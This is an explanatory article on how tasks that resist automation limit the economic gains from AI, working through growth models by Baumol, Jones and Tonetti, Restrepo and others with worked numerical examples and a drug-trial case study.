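# Bottleneck Tasks and the Economic Impact of Partial Automation

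## The argument and the terms it uses

Partial automation means that machines do some of the tasks behind a product and people do the rest. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to keep much of the economy partially automated for a long time, and they argue that total output will meanwhile depend mostly on the work that machines still do badly. A bottleneck task is one that is necessary for output and improves so slowly that it limits the total. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If these economists are right, AI systems could show impressive abilities years or decades before they transform the economy. Other economists have built models in which bottlenecks stop limiting output sooner and growth rises far above any recorded rate.

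Drug development shows the problem on a small scale. On 9 September, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken its drug rentosertib in a Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before a company applies for approval. The company used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review of the field, puts that stage at about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. The trial will give 320 patients in China a daily dose or a placebo for 52 weeks, because its main measure is how much lung capacity a patient loses in a year. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after it starts, if conditions are favourable.

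Even if the next literature search and all of the chemistry were free and instant, the company would still have to recruit patients, wait out the year, manufacture the pills and satisfy a regulator. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski says that the process has many stages and that companies using AI usually speed up one small part of it.

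AI could still help with the later stages if it produced molecules that fail less often. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, nearly 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules have passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. But in Phase II, where researchers first focus on whether a drug works, the rate is about 40 percent, the same as the historical rate.

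### Four premises and a conclusion

Economists generalise from cases like this one to the whole economy. The argument has four premises:

1. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks.
2. The tasks are complements: plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.
3. Some of the tasks resist automation much longer than the rest.
4. Firms cannot move workers and capital into the resistant tasks fast enough to compensate.

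The conclusion is that economic transformation lags behind what the machines can do.

A task here is any unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reading a scan or tightening a bolt. Production takes many tasks. The useful evidence comes from firms, where researchers can check whether speeding up one step increased output of the finished product or only lengthened the queue for the next step.

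Complementarity is a matter of degree, and economists estimate it from how buyers and firms respond when one input becomes cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes complementarity so strong that even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total production finite. Inputs other than human labour can also be bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research, where laboratories spend a large part of their computing power on experiments. If experiments and the ability of AI systems are strong complements, a shortage of computing power slows progress no matter how able the systems become. Data could also run short, although the paper cites work finding that most progress in algorithms lets systems learn more from existing data.

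How long some tasks will resist automation depends partly on technology and partly on law. Relevant evidence includes tests of AI systems on real work, statutes that reserve a decision for a person, and the historical record of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that might resist automation for a long time, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. These are guesses, and the argument is sensitive to them.

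The premise about moving workers and capital is not a claim about friction, and the delay in growth would occur without any. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms reassign workers among tasks instantly and at no cost, and automation makes labour more productive because the same number of people work on fewer tasks. Growth still picks up slowly, since the number of people is limited and they improve slowly at what they do. Friction would lengthen the delay, because retraining takes time, people dislike moving house, and a chemist cannot quickly learn to run a hospital ward. The history of past automation and data from firms show how much this friction matters.

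### Elasticity, cost share, productivity and exposure

The usual measure of complementarity is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Suppose a law firm's document review becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to its courtroom work. If σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, the firm uses only about 3 percent more review for each hour in court, and its spending on review falls relative to its spending on court work. If σ is 2, it uses over 20 percent more, and its relative spending on review rises.

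*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares an elasticity of 0.5 with one of 5 for an occupation in which an AI upgrade doubles the efficiency of the technology. At the higher value, productivity depends much less on the human part of the work. If the human and technological parts start at the same level and count equally, the doubling raises output by a third at 0.5 and by almost half at 5. This modest gap widens as the technology improves further, because output can never more than double at 0.5 but has no upper limit at 5.

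A cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to a task, an input or a sector. If a clinic spends $20 of every $100 on laboratory tests, the cost share of those tests is 20 percent. Jones and Tonetti put software at around 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Cost shares change as prices do. When σ is below 1, an input's cost share falls as it becomes cheaper, even though people use more of it. Computers' share of income in US business has fallen since 2000. A small share today can therefore mean either that a task never mattered much or that it has already become abundant.

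Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined capital and labour. Suppose a country's capital grows by 2 percent in a year and its labour by 1 percent. Economists weight the two by their shares of income. Jones and Tonetti report that these shares have averaged 35 percent for capital and 65 percent for labour in US private business since 1950. With those weights, combined inputs grow by 1.35 percent. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 1.65 percent is TFP growth. Actual TFP growth in US private business averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, so an AI effect of even half a percentage point would be large by historical standards.

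Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. If AI could speed up six of ten equally long tasks, a simple score would be 60 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses such scores to identify where the technology might apply, but warns against using them to forecast employment. Two occupations can have the same score even though AI affects essential tasks in one and minor tasks in the other. Gans starts from a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will work on the other 10 percent. That may happen, but Gans points out that lawyers with the same 90 percent score may instead have less legal work, and firms may need fewer of them.

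### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met a version of the bottleneck problem in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that several processors can share. The rest takes as long as ever. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take a process that lasts 100 hours, and let 90 of them become ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, the other 10 stay, and the process now lasts 19 hours. It is 100/19, or 5.3, times faster. Further improvement in the fast part brings less and less:

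| Speed-up of the 90-hour part | Total time | Speed-up of the whole | Slow part's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 2 times | 55 hours | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 | 92% |
| Instant | 10 hours | 10 | 100% |

If 90 hours of a 100-hour process are sped up and the other 10 stay as they are, the whole process can never become more than 10 times faster. Both sides of the debate can use this result. Speeding up the fast part further soon adds little, but extending it to more of the process adds a great deal. If the fast part covers 99 hours instead of 90, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 100 times.

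The possible speedup is small for drugs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives stage lengths that add up to about 117 months, including 31 before the first human trial. Eliminating those 31 months would make development about 1.36 times faster. Replacing the 31 months with the longer estimate of four to five years for discovery raises the figure to only 1.6 to 1.7.

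When a process involves people, Amdahl's formula also optimistically assumes that they move to the slow task. Until they do, the gain can be zero. Suppose a translation agency has ten employees, nine who draft and one who checks, and together they finish ten documents a day. AI then makes drafting ten times faster. If everyone stays in place, the agency still finishes ten documents a day, because the one checker can't handle more. If about half of the staff switch to checking, it finishes almost 53, which matches the 5.3-fold gain from Amdahl's formula. If drafting took no time and all ten people checked, it would finish 100.

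In another respect, the formula is too strict because it assumes that every document needs exactly the same amount of checking, which means σ is zero. Customers might accept lighter checking if drafts became very cheap. Under Jones and Tonetti's equations, the ceiling for a process that is 90 percent automated is about 27 instead of 10 if σ is 0.3 and workers are free to move. This sensitivity to small changes in σ is one reason economists put so much effort into estimating it.

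### Capability and adoption in 2026

The question has become pressing because AI's capability has moved far ahead of finished output. In a talk in May 2026, Jones noted that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Businesses are also paying for AI. Insilico Medicine reports that its revenue almost quadrupled, to about $106 million, in the first half of 2026, and that it nominated nine drug candidates in under nine months. Yet the money came from licences and collaborations with other drug companies, and no regulator has approved rentosertib, which Insilico describes as the first drug candidate from generative AI. This is only one company, but it fits the pattern that the bottleneck argument predicts, with rapid adoption in the step that AI improves and little change so far in what reaches the final customer.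 Expectations have split accordingly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts AI researchers and executives, who expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, with economists whose papers put output about 4 percent higher by 2040. He attributes the gap largely to weak links.

### Delayed growth and growth that never accelerates

An economist can accept all four premises and still expect AI to transform the economy eventually. Jones, for example, told his audience that growth could explode, "but slowly". The blog Conversable Economist, summarizing his work, also predicts modest effects "for a decade or two".

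The claim that growth will never accelerate is much stronger, and it needs the stronger premise that some essential tasks will never be automated. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent. Output rises considerably but remains finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. If machines take over every task at some date, the same model produces explosive growth, a term economists often reserve for 30 percent a year or more. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the outcome depends on the details.

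The pace of automation also affects whether bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this literature and contrasts two results. Aghion and colleagues find that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded, while Davidson and colleagues' model allows a growth explosion despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

Growth figures may not reveal for a long time whether bottlenecks are permanent. When Jones and Tonetti project the historical pace of automation forward, growth looks the same with or without permanent bottlenecks for the next 75 years. The difference appears much sooner in their simulation where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are some essential tasks that only people can ever do.

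## How output depends on the tasks left to people

The economics of bottleneck tasks began with a paper about city budgets. In the 1960s, large American cities kept running short of money, even under mayors who had promised to cut waste. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) argued that this happened because cities mostly provide services such as schooling, and rising productivity in the rest of the economy makes these services more expensive.

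### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol divided the economy into two sectors and ignored all costs except labour. In the progressive sector, which includes most manufacturing, output per hour grows at a steady rate *r*. In the stagnant sector it does not grow, because the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences don't want it played faster. Wages rise together in both sectors, since workers would otherwise leave the stagnant one. If factory productivity and wages both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of making an air conditioner stays the same, while the cost of performing the quintet rises by 2 percent a year.

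What happens next depends on the buyers. If they keep spending the same fraction of their income on each sector, the workforce stays divided as it was, and the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to the other's. Baumol thought theatre was already going that way. Higher education was not, because families paid the rising fees to get their children into attractive jobs. If buyers insist on a fixed ratio between the two outputs, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant sector, and after *t* years the whole economy grows at the rate

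*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)).

Here *K* is the initial number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker. Suppose half of the workers start in each sector and *r* is 2 percent. Output growth starts at 1 percent a year and falls to 0.54 percent after 50 years and 0.24 percent after 100. By then, 88 percent of workers are in the stagnant sector. Total output approaches twice its starting level but never reaches it.

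Baumol's slowdown occurs only if buyers keep buying the stagnant product as its price rises. If they give it up instead, it does not hold back total output. Baumol also conceded that technology can change what buyers will accept, since the mass media had already produced close substitutes for live performance with vastly higher output per hour.

### Machines that take over tasks

Baumol's activities are progressive or stagnant by nature and stay that way. Automation turns human tasks into machine tasks, and the economist Joseph Zeira built a model of this in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it in a simple form, in which output is a product of many tasks:

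*Y* = *A* × *X*₁^*a*₁ × *X*₂^*a*₂ × … × *X*ₙ^*a*ₙ.

*A* stands for the general level of technology, and the exponents, which measure each task's importance, add up to 1. A worker produces one unit of any task. Once a machine can do the task, one unit of capital produces it instead. If firms assign workers and capital as well as they can, then apart from a constant the whole thing reduces to

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*),

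where *K* is now the economy's capital, *L* is its labour and *a* is the combined importance of the tasks that machines do. Output per worker grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − *a*), where *g* is the growth rate of *A*. The division by 1 − *a* reflects a feedback loop: extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. If *g* is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the work and 10 percent when they do nine tenths.

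This prediction does not fit the past. Two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, yet both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors, including Charles Jones, instead returned to Baumol's idea and lowered the elasticity of substitution below the value of 1 in Zeira's product formula.

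### Why every task is essential when σ is below 1

The function they used has a constant elasticity of substitution, hence its usual name, CES. For *n* tasks it is

*Y* = [*a*₁*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + *a*ₙ*Y*ₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ are the amounts of each task and the *a*'s are again their weights. Everything turns on the sign of the exponents. When σ is below 1 they are negative; at σ = 0.3 the inner one is −7/3. A negative exponent turns a large amount into a small term and a small amount into a large one. If the amount of some task falls to zero, its term becomes infinite, the sum becomes infinite with it, and the negative outer exponent turns an infinite sum into zero output. No task can drop out, however small its weight. If the amount of a task becomes infinite, its term disappears, but the terms of all the other tasks are still in the sum, so output stays finite.

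Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and they spread capital and labour evenly. Each automated task then gets *K*/β units of capital, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − β) workers. The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where both exponents are −1. The table starts with an economy that has three machines per worker and half its tasks automated.

| Machines per worker | Share of tasks done by machines | Output (first row = 100) | Labour's share of income |
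|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 100 | 75% |
| 30 | 50% | 129 | 97% |
| 3 | 75% | 133 | 25% |
| 30 | 75% | 410 | 77% |

Ten times as many machines on the same tasks raise output by only 29 percent. They also raise labour's share of income through the Baumol effect, because machine work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to the human tasks. Automating another quarter of the tasks with no extra machines raises output slightly more than the tenfold increase does, and the two changes together quadruple output.

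Output in the third row is so high because the same workers now do half as many tasks, so each of those tasks has twice as many people. With σ below 1, automation acts like an improvement in labour rather than in capital, which Aghion and colleagues found surprising. It also spreads the existing capital more thinly, so it can go too far. With three machines per worker, automating more than 75 percent of the tasks in this example would lower output, because each automated task would then have fewer machines than each remaining task has workers.

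Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding machines to tasks that are already automated lowers it. If the two effects are about equally strong, the share barely changes, which would explain how it could have been so stable in the twentieth century despite two centuries of automation.

### The gain from automating some tasks perfectly

Jones and Tonetti apply the same function to an extreme case in which some group of tasks becomes infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changes. The effect on output depends only on σ and the group's cost share *s*.

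In a competitive market a task earns in proportion to what a little more of it would add to output. For a CES function this means that a task's cost share equals its term's share of the sum inside the brackets. If the group has cost share *s*, infinite productivity deletes its terms and leaves 1 − *s* of the old sum. The outer exponent converts that back into output, which rises by the factor

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

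When the cost share *s* is small, the percentage gain is roughly *s* times σ/(1 − σ). The gain is about equal to *s* at σ = 0.5 and smaller at lower values of σ. It grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, at 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive labour, at about one third. The second figure assumes that AI could do half of the work done by labour, which receives about two thirds of GDP.

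| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2.0% | +6.2% |
| Cognitive labour (one third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent where the table has 19; the formula gives 1.190.)

The gains in the software row are small for any σ in this range, so economists who doubt that AI coding tools will have large effects can rely on them without settling how substitutable tasks are. The gains in the cognitive row range from less than a decade of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year to more than a tripling of income, so the measured value of σ, which a later section discusses, matters a great deal for that row.

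The formula leaves out research and holds every other input fixed. Systems that could do all cognitive work would presumably also help invent better machines for the other two thirds of the economy, and Jones and Tonetti need a separate model for that effect.

### Where the displaced workers go

In the cognitive-labour example, holding other inputs fixed leaves half of the workforce idle. If these people instead take up the remaining human tasks, and earn the same and work as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks doubles. The same CES calculation at σ = 0.3 then gives a 48 percent rise in output instead of 19 percent. Output rises no further because the buildings and machines that accounted for the last third of GDP have not increased, and they now make up 83 percent of all costs. If investment eventually doubled these as well, the gain would reach 138 percent.

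The effect is larger when automation goes further. Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, the tasks are identical, and machines then become infinitely productive at 95 percent of them. If σ is 0.3 and no workers change tasks, output rises by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers as before, and output is 20 times higher again, or about 72 times its original level. In general, free movement changes the exponent in the formula from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ).

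| Share of tasks automated perfectly (σ = 0.3) | Output if workers stay put | Output if all move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

When Jones and Tonetti discuss an economy with 95 percent of its tasks automated, they give the most that output could rise if workers stayed in their original tasks, which is a factor of 3.6. Workers move freely between tasks in their full model, and the maximum factor is then 20 times as large.

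Output rises substantially even if only some displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. When 95 percent of tasks are automated, output is about 10 times its original level if a tenth of these workers move, and 38 times if half do. The table also shows that the largest gains come late. If all displaced workers move, automating the first half of tasks less than triples output, while going from 95 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. Jones also concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

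The calculation that displaced workers could multiply output by 72 is not a forecast. It assumes that the twentieth carer in a nursing home adds as much as the first, that the newcomers can do the work, and that they need no extra rooms or equipment. Baumol expected wages in different sectors to move together because all labour markets have some mobility "in the long run", which could mean decades. For some bottlenecks, the number of workers hardly matters. Twenty times as many doctors, for example, would not shorten the year-long rentosertib trial.

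The increase in output from moving workers to the remaining tasks is also a one-time gain. Once everyone works on the last 5 percent of tasks, further growth has to come from another source.

### If machines take over every task

Full automation is the fastest of the three long-run paths that Jones and Tonetti distinguish. Output is then simply *BK*, the amount of capital times its productivity *B*, and labour no longer limits it. The economy can build machines with machines. Capital grows each year by the part of output that people invest, minus what wears out:

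growth of capital = investment rate × *B* − depreciation rate.

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and that the capital stock starts at 2.5 years of output, so *B* starts at 0.4. Capital then grows by an unremarkable 3 percent a year. Once *B* has doubled, capital grows by 11 percent a year, and after another doubling by 27 percent. Output grows faster than capital by the growth rate of *B*. The growth rate keeps rising as long as machines keep improving.

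In the version of their paper published in 2019, also called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones separate two kinds of explosion. If machines take over only the production of goods, growth rates rise without limit but income is finite at every date. If machines take over research too, and old ideas make new ones easier to find, income becomes infinite in finite time. With σ below 1 both results need every task to be automated. With σ equal to 1, a large enough share of the tasks is sufficient. (The published proof of that last claim contained a wrong step, which Jones acknowledges in an annotated copy, and Philip Trammell has supplied a correct one.)

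Full automation does not remove every bottleneck. Good ideas may become harder to find, for machines as well as people. Aghion and colleagues also point out that an essential task can be fully automated and still improve slowly. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not visibly accelerated.

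Land and minerals could also be a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put natural resources at less than 5 percent of income and see no clear rise in that share. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is 1, growth settles at *g*/(1 − *a*), as in Zeira's model, where *a* is capital's share. Full automation would raise that share from about 33 to 95 percent, and growth from about 1.5 times *g* to 20 times *g*. If the elasticity is below 1, land eventually stops growth altogether. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface.

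### If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero

On a slower path, machines keep taking over human tasks but never finish. Suppose that each year they take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The same workforce crowds onto an ever smaller set of tasks, and in the model of Aghion and colleagues output per person eventually grows at the steady rate

θ/(1 − σ).

At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take on 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year to produce 2 percent growth without other technical progress. In a simulation with 2 percent growth, the human share of tasks tends to zero while labour still earns about two thirds of all income, because the tasks people still do are essential and expensive.

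Growth stays on this steady path only if machines do not get better at tasks they already perform and automation is not too fast relative to investment. In practice machines do improve, as when ploughs gave way to tractors and then to combine harvesters. When Aghion and colleagues allow for such improvement, growth generally no longer settles at a constant rate, and in one of their simulations it keeps accelerating while capital's share stays the same.

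Jones and Tonetti go further and let research produce both the better machines and the automation. The long-run growth rate of income per person on this path is then

Φ*n*/(1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth and Φ (phi) measures how strongly new ideas feed back into the production of further ideas, by way of better machines, more output and more investment. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, Φ = 0.5 means growth of 1 percent and Φ = 0.9 means growth of 9 percent. At 1 or above there is no steady rate and growth explodes, even though some human tasks always remain. Small errors in Φ matter enormously near 1, and one of the two values that Jones and Tonetti derive from past data is just below it.

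### If some tasks always need people

On the third path, income per person eventually grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks that machines never take over. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year. They chose it by introspection, to fit the small contribution of human improvement in their historical estimates. They suggest that today's graduates, without a computer, probably don't write much better essays than 1950 graduates did.

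An economy growing by only half a percent a year can still be far richer than it was before automation. In the example with 95 percent of tasks automated and free movement of workers, growth slows to that rate when income is 72 times the original. Growth slows because automated output becomes abundant and takes a falling share of spending, and national accounts weight each activity's growth by that share. If automated output were still rising by 50 percent a year but took only 1 percent of spending, it would add half a percentage point to growth.

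Growth figures still matter along the way. A 72-fold increase over a century would take average growth of about 4.4 percent a year, more than double the 2 percent at which Jones and Tonetti start their simulation. Over three centuries, the average would be 1.4 percent. If growth stayed low throughout a short transition, that would mean either that the gains were small or that they were missing from the statistics, which can happen when new products appear or quality improves faster than statisticians can track.

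## Models in which the last bottleneck tasks are automated

Each of Jones and Tonetti's three long-run paths starts from an assumption about whether machines ever take over the last human tasks. Other economists have tried to derive the answer from costs. A task that holds back a growing economy becomes more and more valuable, which gives firms more reason to automate it. In several models, machines eventually do all the essential work, but the models differ in their assumptions about how hard the last tasks are to automate.

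### A price in compute for every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives every task a price in compute, the processing power of the economy's chips and data centres. The amount of work done on a task is

*L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the human labour in the task, *Q* is the compute assigned to it and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. He makes two assumptions. Algorithms improve until α is finite for every task, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and compute grows without limit.

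Restrepo expects people to keep some tasks because α, though finite, can be so large that automating them would waste compute. He includes physical work by letting *Q* stand for energy as well as computation. For work that seems to need a human touch, he argues that quantity can make up for the lack of it. An AI therapist that is always available and knows the patient perfectly might use a vast amount of compute, so α would be high but finite.

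He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. The definition does not depend on how fast the work improves. His examples include food, shelter, energy, logistics and science. All other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can outgrow it while its price stays bounded. He suggests hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

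With a CES production function, every task is a bottleneck by this definition, even when σ is above 1. The value of an extra unit of a task is proportional to (output/amount of the task)^(1/σ), which rises without limit if output grows and the amount of the task does not. Restrepo's result therefore does not depend on tasks being complements. Work can be supplementary only under a different production function, in which even the first unit of a task has limited value.

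Suppose machines did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest. As compute grew, only the machines' part would expand, so the value of an extra unit of human work would rise without limit. Replacing that unit costs α times the price of compute. Because this cost stays bounded, automation would eventually be worthwhile for any value of α.

A small example with two equally weighted tasks and a σ of 0.5 shows the timing. Replacing one unit of human work takes one unit of compute in the easy task and 1,000 in the hard task. All 100 workers in the economy do the hard task.

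| Compute | Output | Human share of the hard task | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 100% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 207 | 94% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 376 | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,067 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000,000 | 18,980 | 1% | 1% |

Output only doubles over the first hundredfold increase in compute, consistent with the bottleneck argument, but grows by a factor of 92 over the next thousandfold increase. Machines start doing the hard task when compute reaches about 3,200. An observer would have trouble noticing the change when compute is 10,000, because output is then 207, compared with 198 if machines could never do the hard task.

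### Why output becomes linear in compute

Once compute is in use in every task, a worker is worth exactly the compute that he or she saves. People and machines then form a single pool of resources, and if all work is a bottleneck, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + compute equivalent of all workers),

where *A* is a constant. Before automation, compute and labour multiplied each other's effect, so a shortage of either one held back output. Now they add up. In the example, *A* is about 0.0019 and the 100 workers are equivalent to 100,000 units of compute. The wage nearly quadruples until machines enter the hard task and then stops rising, because nobody will pay a worker more than the replacement costs. Restrepo proves that total wages stay above their level before AGI if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, but labour's share of income tends to zero.

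Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which is often taken to mean that people and machines should each specialise. His reason is that only one of the two countries in Ricardo's own example has to specialise. When one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

In the long run, output grows as fast as compute. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If compute kept growing at that rate after full automation, output would too. But during those decades computers were a small part of the economy, and the rest of the economy paid for them. An economy that consists almost entirely of compute would have to finance the same growth from its own output. The model doesn't address this problem because it takes the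 growth of compute as given.

Restrepo then lets compute do research as well. In this version, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent a year. He stresses that this does not lead to a singularity, in which income becomes infinite in finite time. Such growth would still count as explosive by the usual definition.

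The route to this end state depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, firms automate the tasks of each group of workers in order, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes feasible. Workers whose tasks cannot yet be automated then earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated.

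Output can keep growing with compute while people still do supplementary work, such as jobs in hotels and theatres. High employment in these jobs therefore does not mean, as is often inferred, that growth is being held back.

### Scarce compute and impossible tasks

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that his definition of AGI is stricter than he needs. Compute could hardly replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But if the economy can do without more athletes, automating some set of tasks that can sustain growth on their own is enough. This weaker condition helps Restrepo's argument only if the remaining human tasks are supplementary. That depends on what people want to buy, and Thompson and colleagues point out that rising incomes have shifted demand towards healthcare, education and entertainment.

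They also doubt that doubling compute and labour would always double output, because rare earth minerals and other materials could run short. AI would then have to replace those inputs as well as human work.

Their most damaging criticism is that compute could stop growing before there is enough to automate the last tasks. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and growth in performance per dollar slowed as well. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate, because they lower α. Thompson and colleagues estimate that they produced a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2014 and 2023, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. If both hardware and algorithms stopped improving, spending would have to rise in proportion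 to compute. Automation might then stay too expensive to be worthwhile, and compute could stop growing. They cite a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for many feasible tasks for decades, even if costs halved every year.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions the other assumption, that α is always finite. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are harder than logic for machines but easier for people. Bara supposes that some essential physical tasks have an infinite α. He also says that Restrepo assumes the same α for every task, but α already varies between tasks in Restrepo's model, and only the infinite values are new. If σ equals 1 between cognitive and physical work, labour keeps a constant share of income forever, and output keeps growing at a fraction of the growth rate of compute. For example,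 if physical work has half the weight and the workforce neither grows nor becomes more productive, compute growth of 20 percent a year produces output growth of 10 percent.

Growth this fast is possible with a permanent human bottleneck only because σ is 1. If σ were below 1, a fixed amount of the human work would cap output, as in Jones and Tonetti's third path. Growth stops only if some tasks are impossible to automate and tasks are also strong complements.

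Bara also works through an example with finite compute requirements. He assumes that automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as automating an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines then take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. The example has a workforce equivalent to only about 500,000 full-time workers. With 100 million, both dates would be about 26 years later. The gap between the dates depends heavily on how fast compute grows. It is 81 years at Bara's rate, but would be 23 if compute doubled every year.

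### Whether human tasks have a most complex one

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh order tasks by complexity and let machines perform increasingly complex ones over time. Their results depend on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach it, automation is complete and wages collapse. If there are always more complex tasks for people to do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever.

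The human share of tasks also depends on how quickly the number of tasks falls as complexity rises. Suppose that the complexity machines can handle doubles every few years and people still do 10 percent of the tasks. If complex tasks are fairly common, each doubling might halve the human share, to 5 percent and then 2.5 percent. This pattern produces the steady growth in Aghion and colleagues' model. If the number of tasks instead falls exponentially with complexity, each doubling squares the human share, which drops to 1 percent and then 0.01 percent. Neither case requires that there be a last task, but in the second, people soon do almost none of the tasks.

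Wages can also collapse before automation is complete. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, while new capital makes those workers more valuable. If automation proceeds faster than investment, labour becomes too abundant and wages fall. Scarce inputs that can't be reproduced make the decline worse, but automating research can raise the returns to all inputs, including labour.

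Neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo explains why machines get better at one task sooner than at another. Data offer one explanation.

### Machines that learn from the work itself

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that machines become more productive at a task as data about it accumulate, and that doing the task produces the data. This includes human work, so people gradually train their own replacements. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to

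(data)^η,

where η is between 0 and 1, so that each extra amount of data helps less than the one before. The formula follows research on how the errors of language models decline with more training data. It also requires productivity to rise as errors fall, which Farboodi and colleagues themselves call a substantial assumption.

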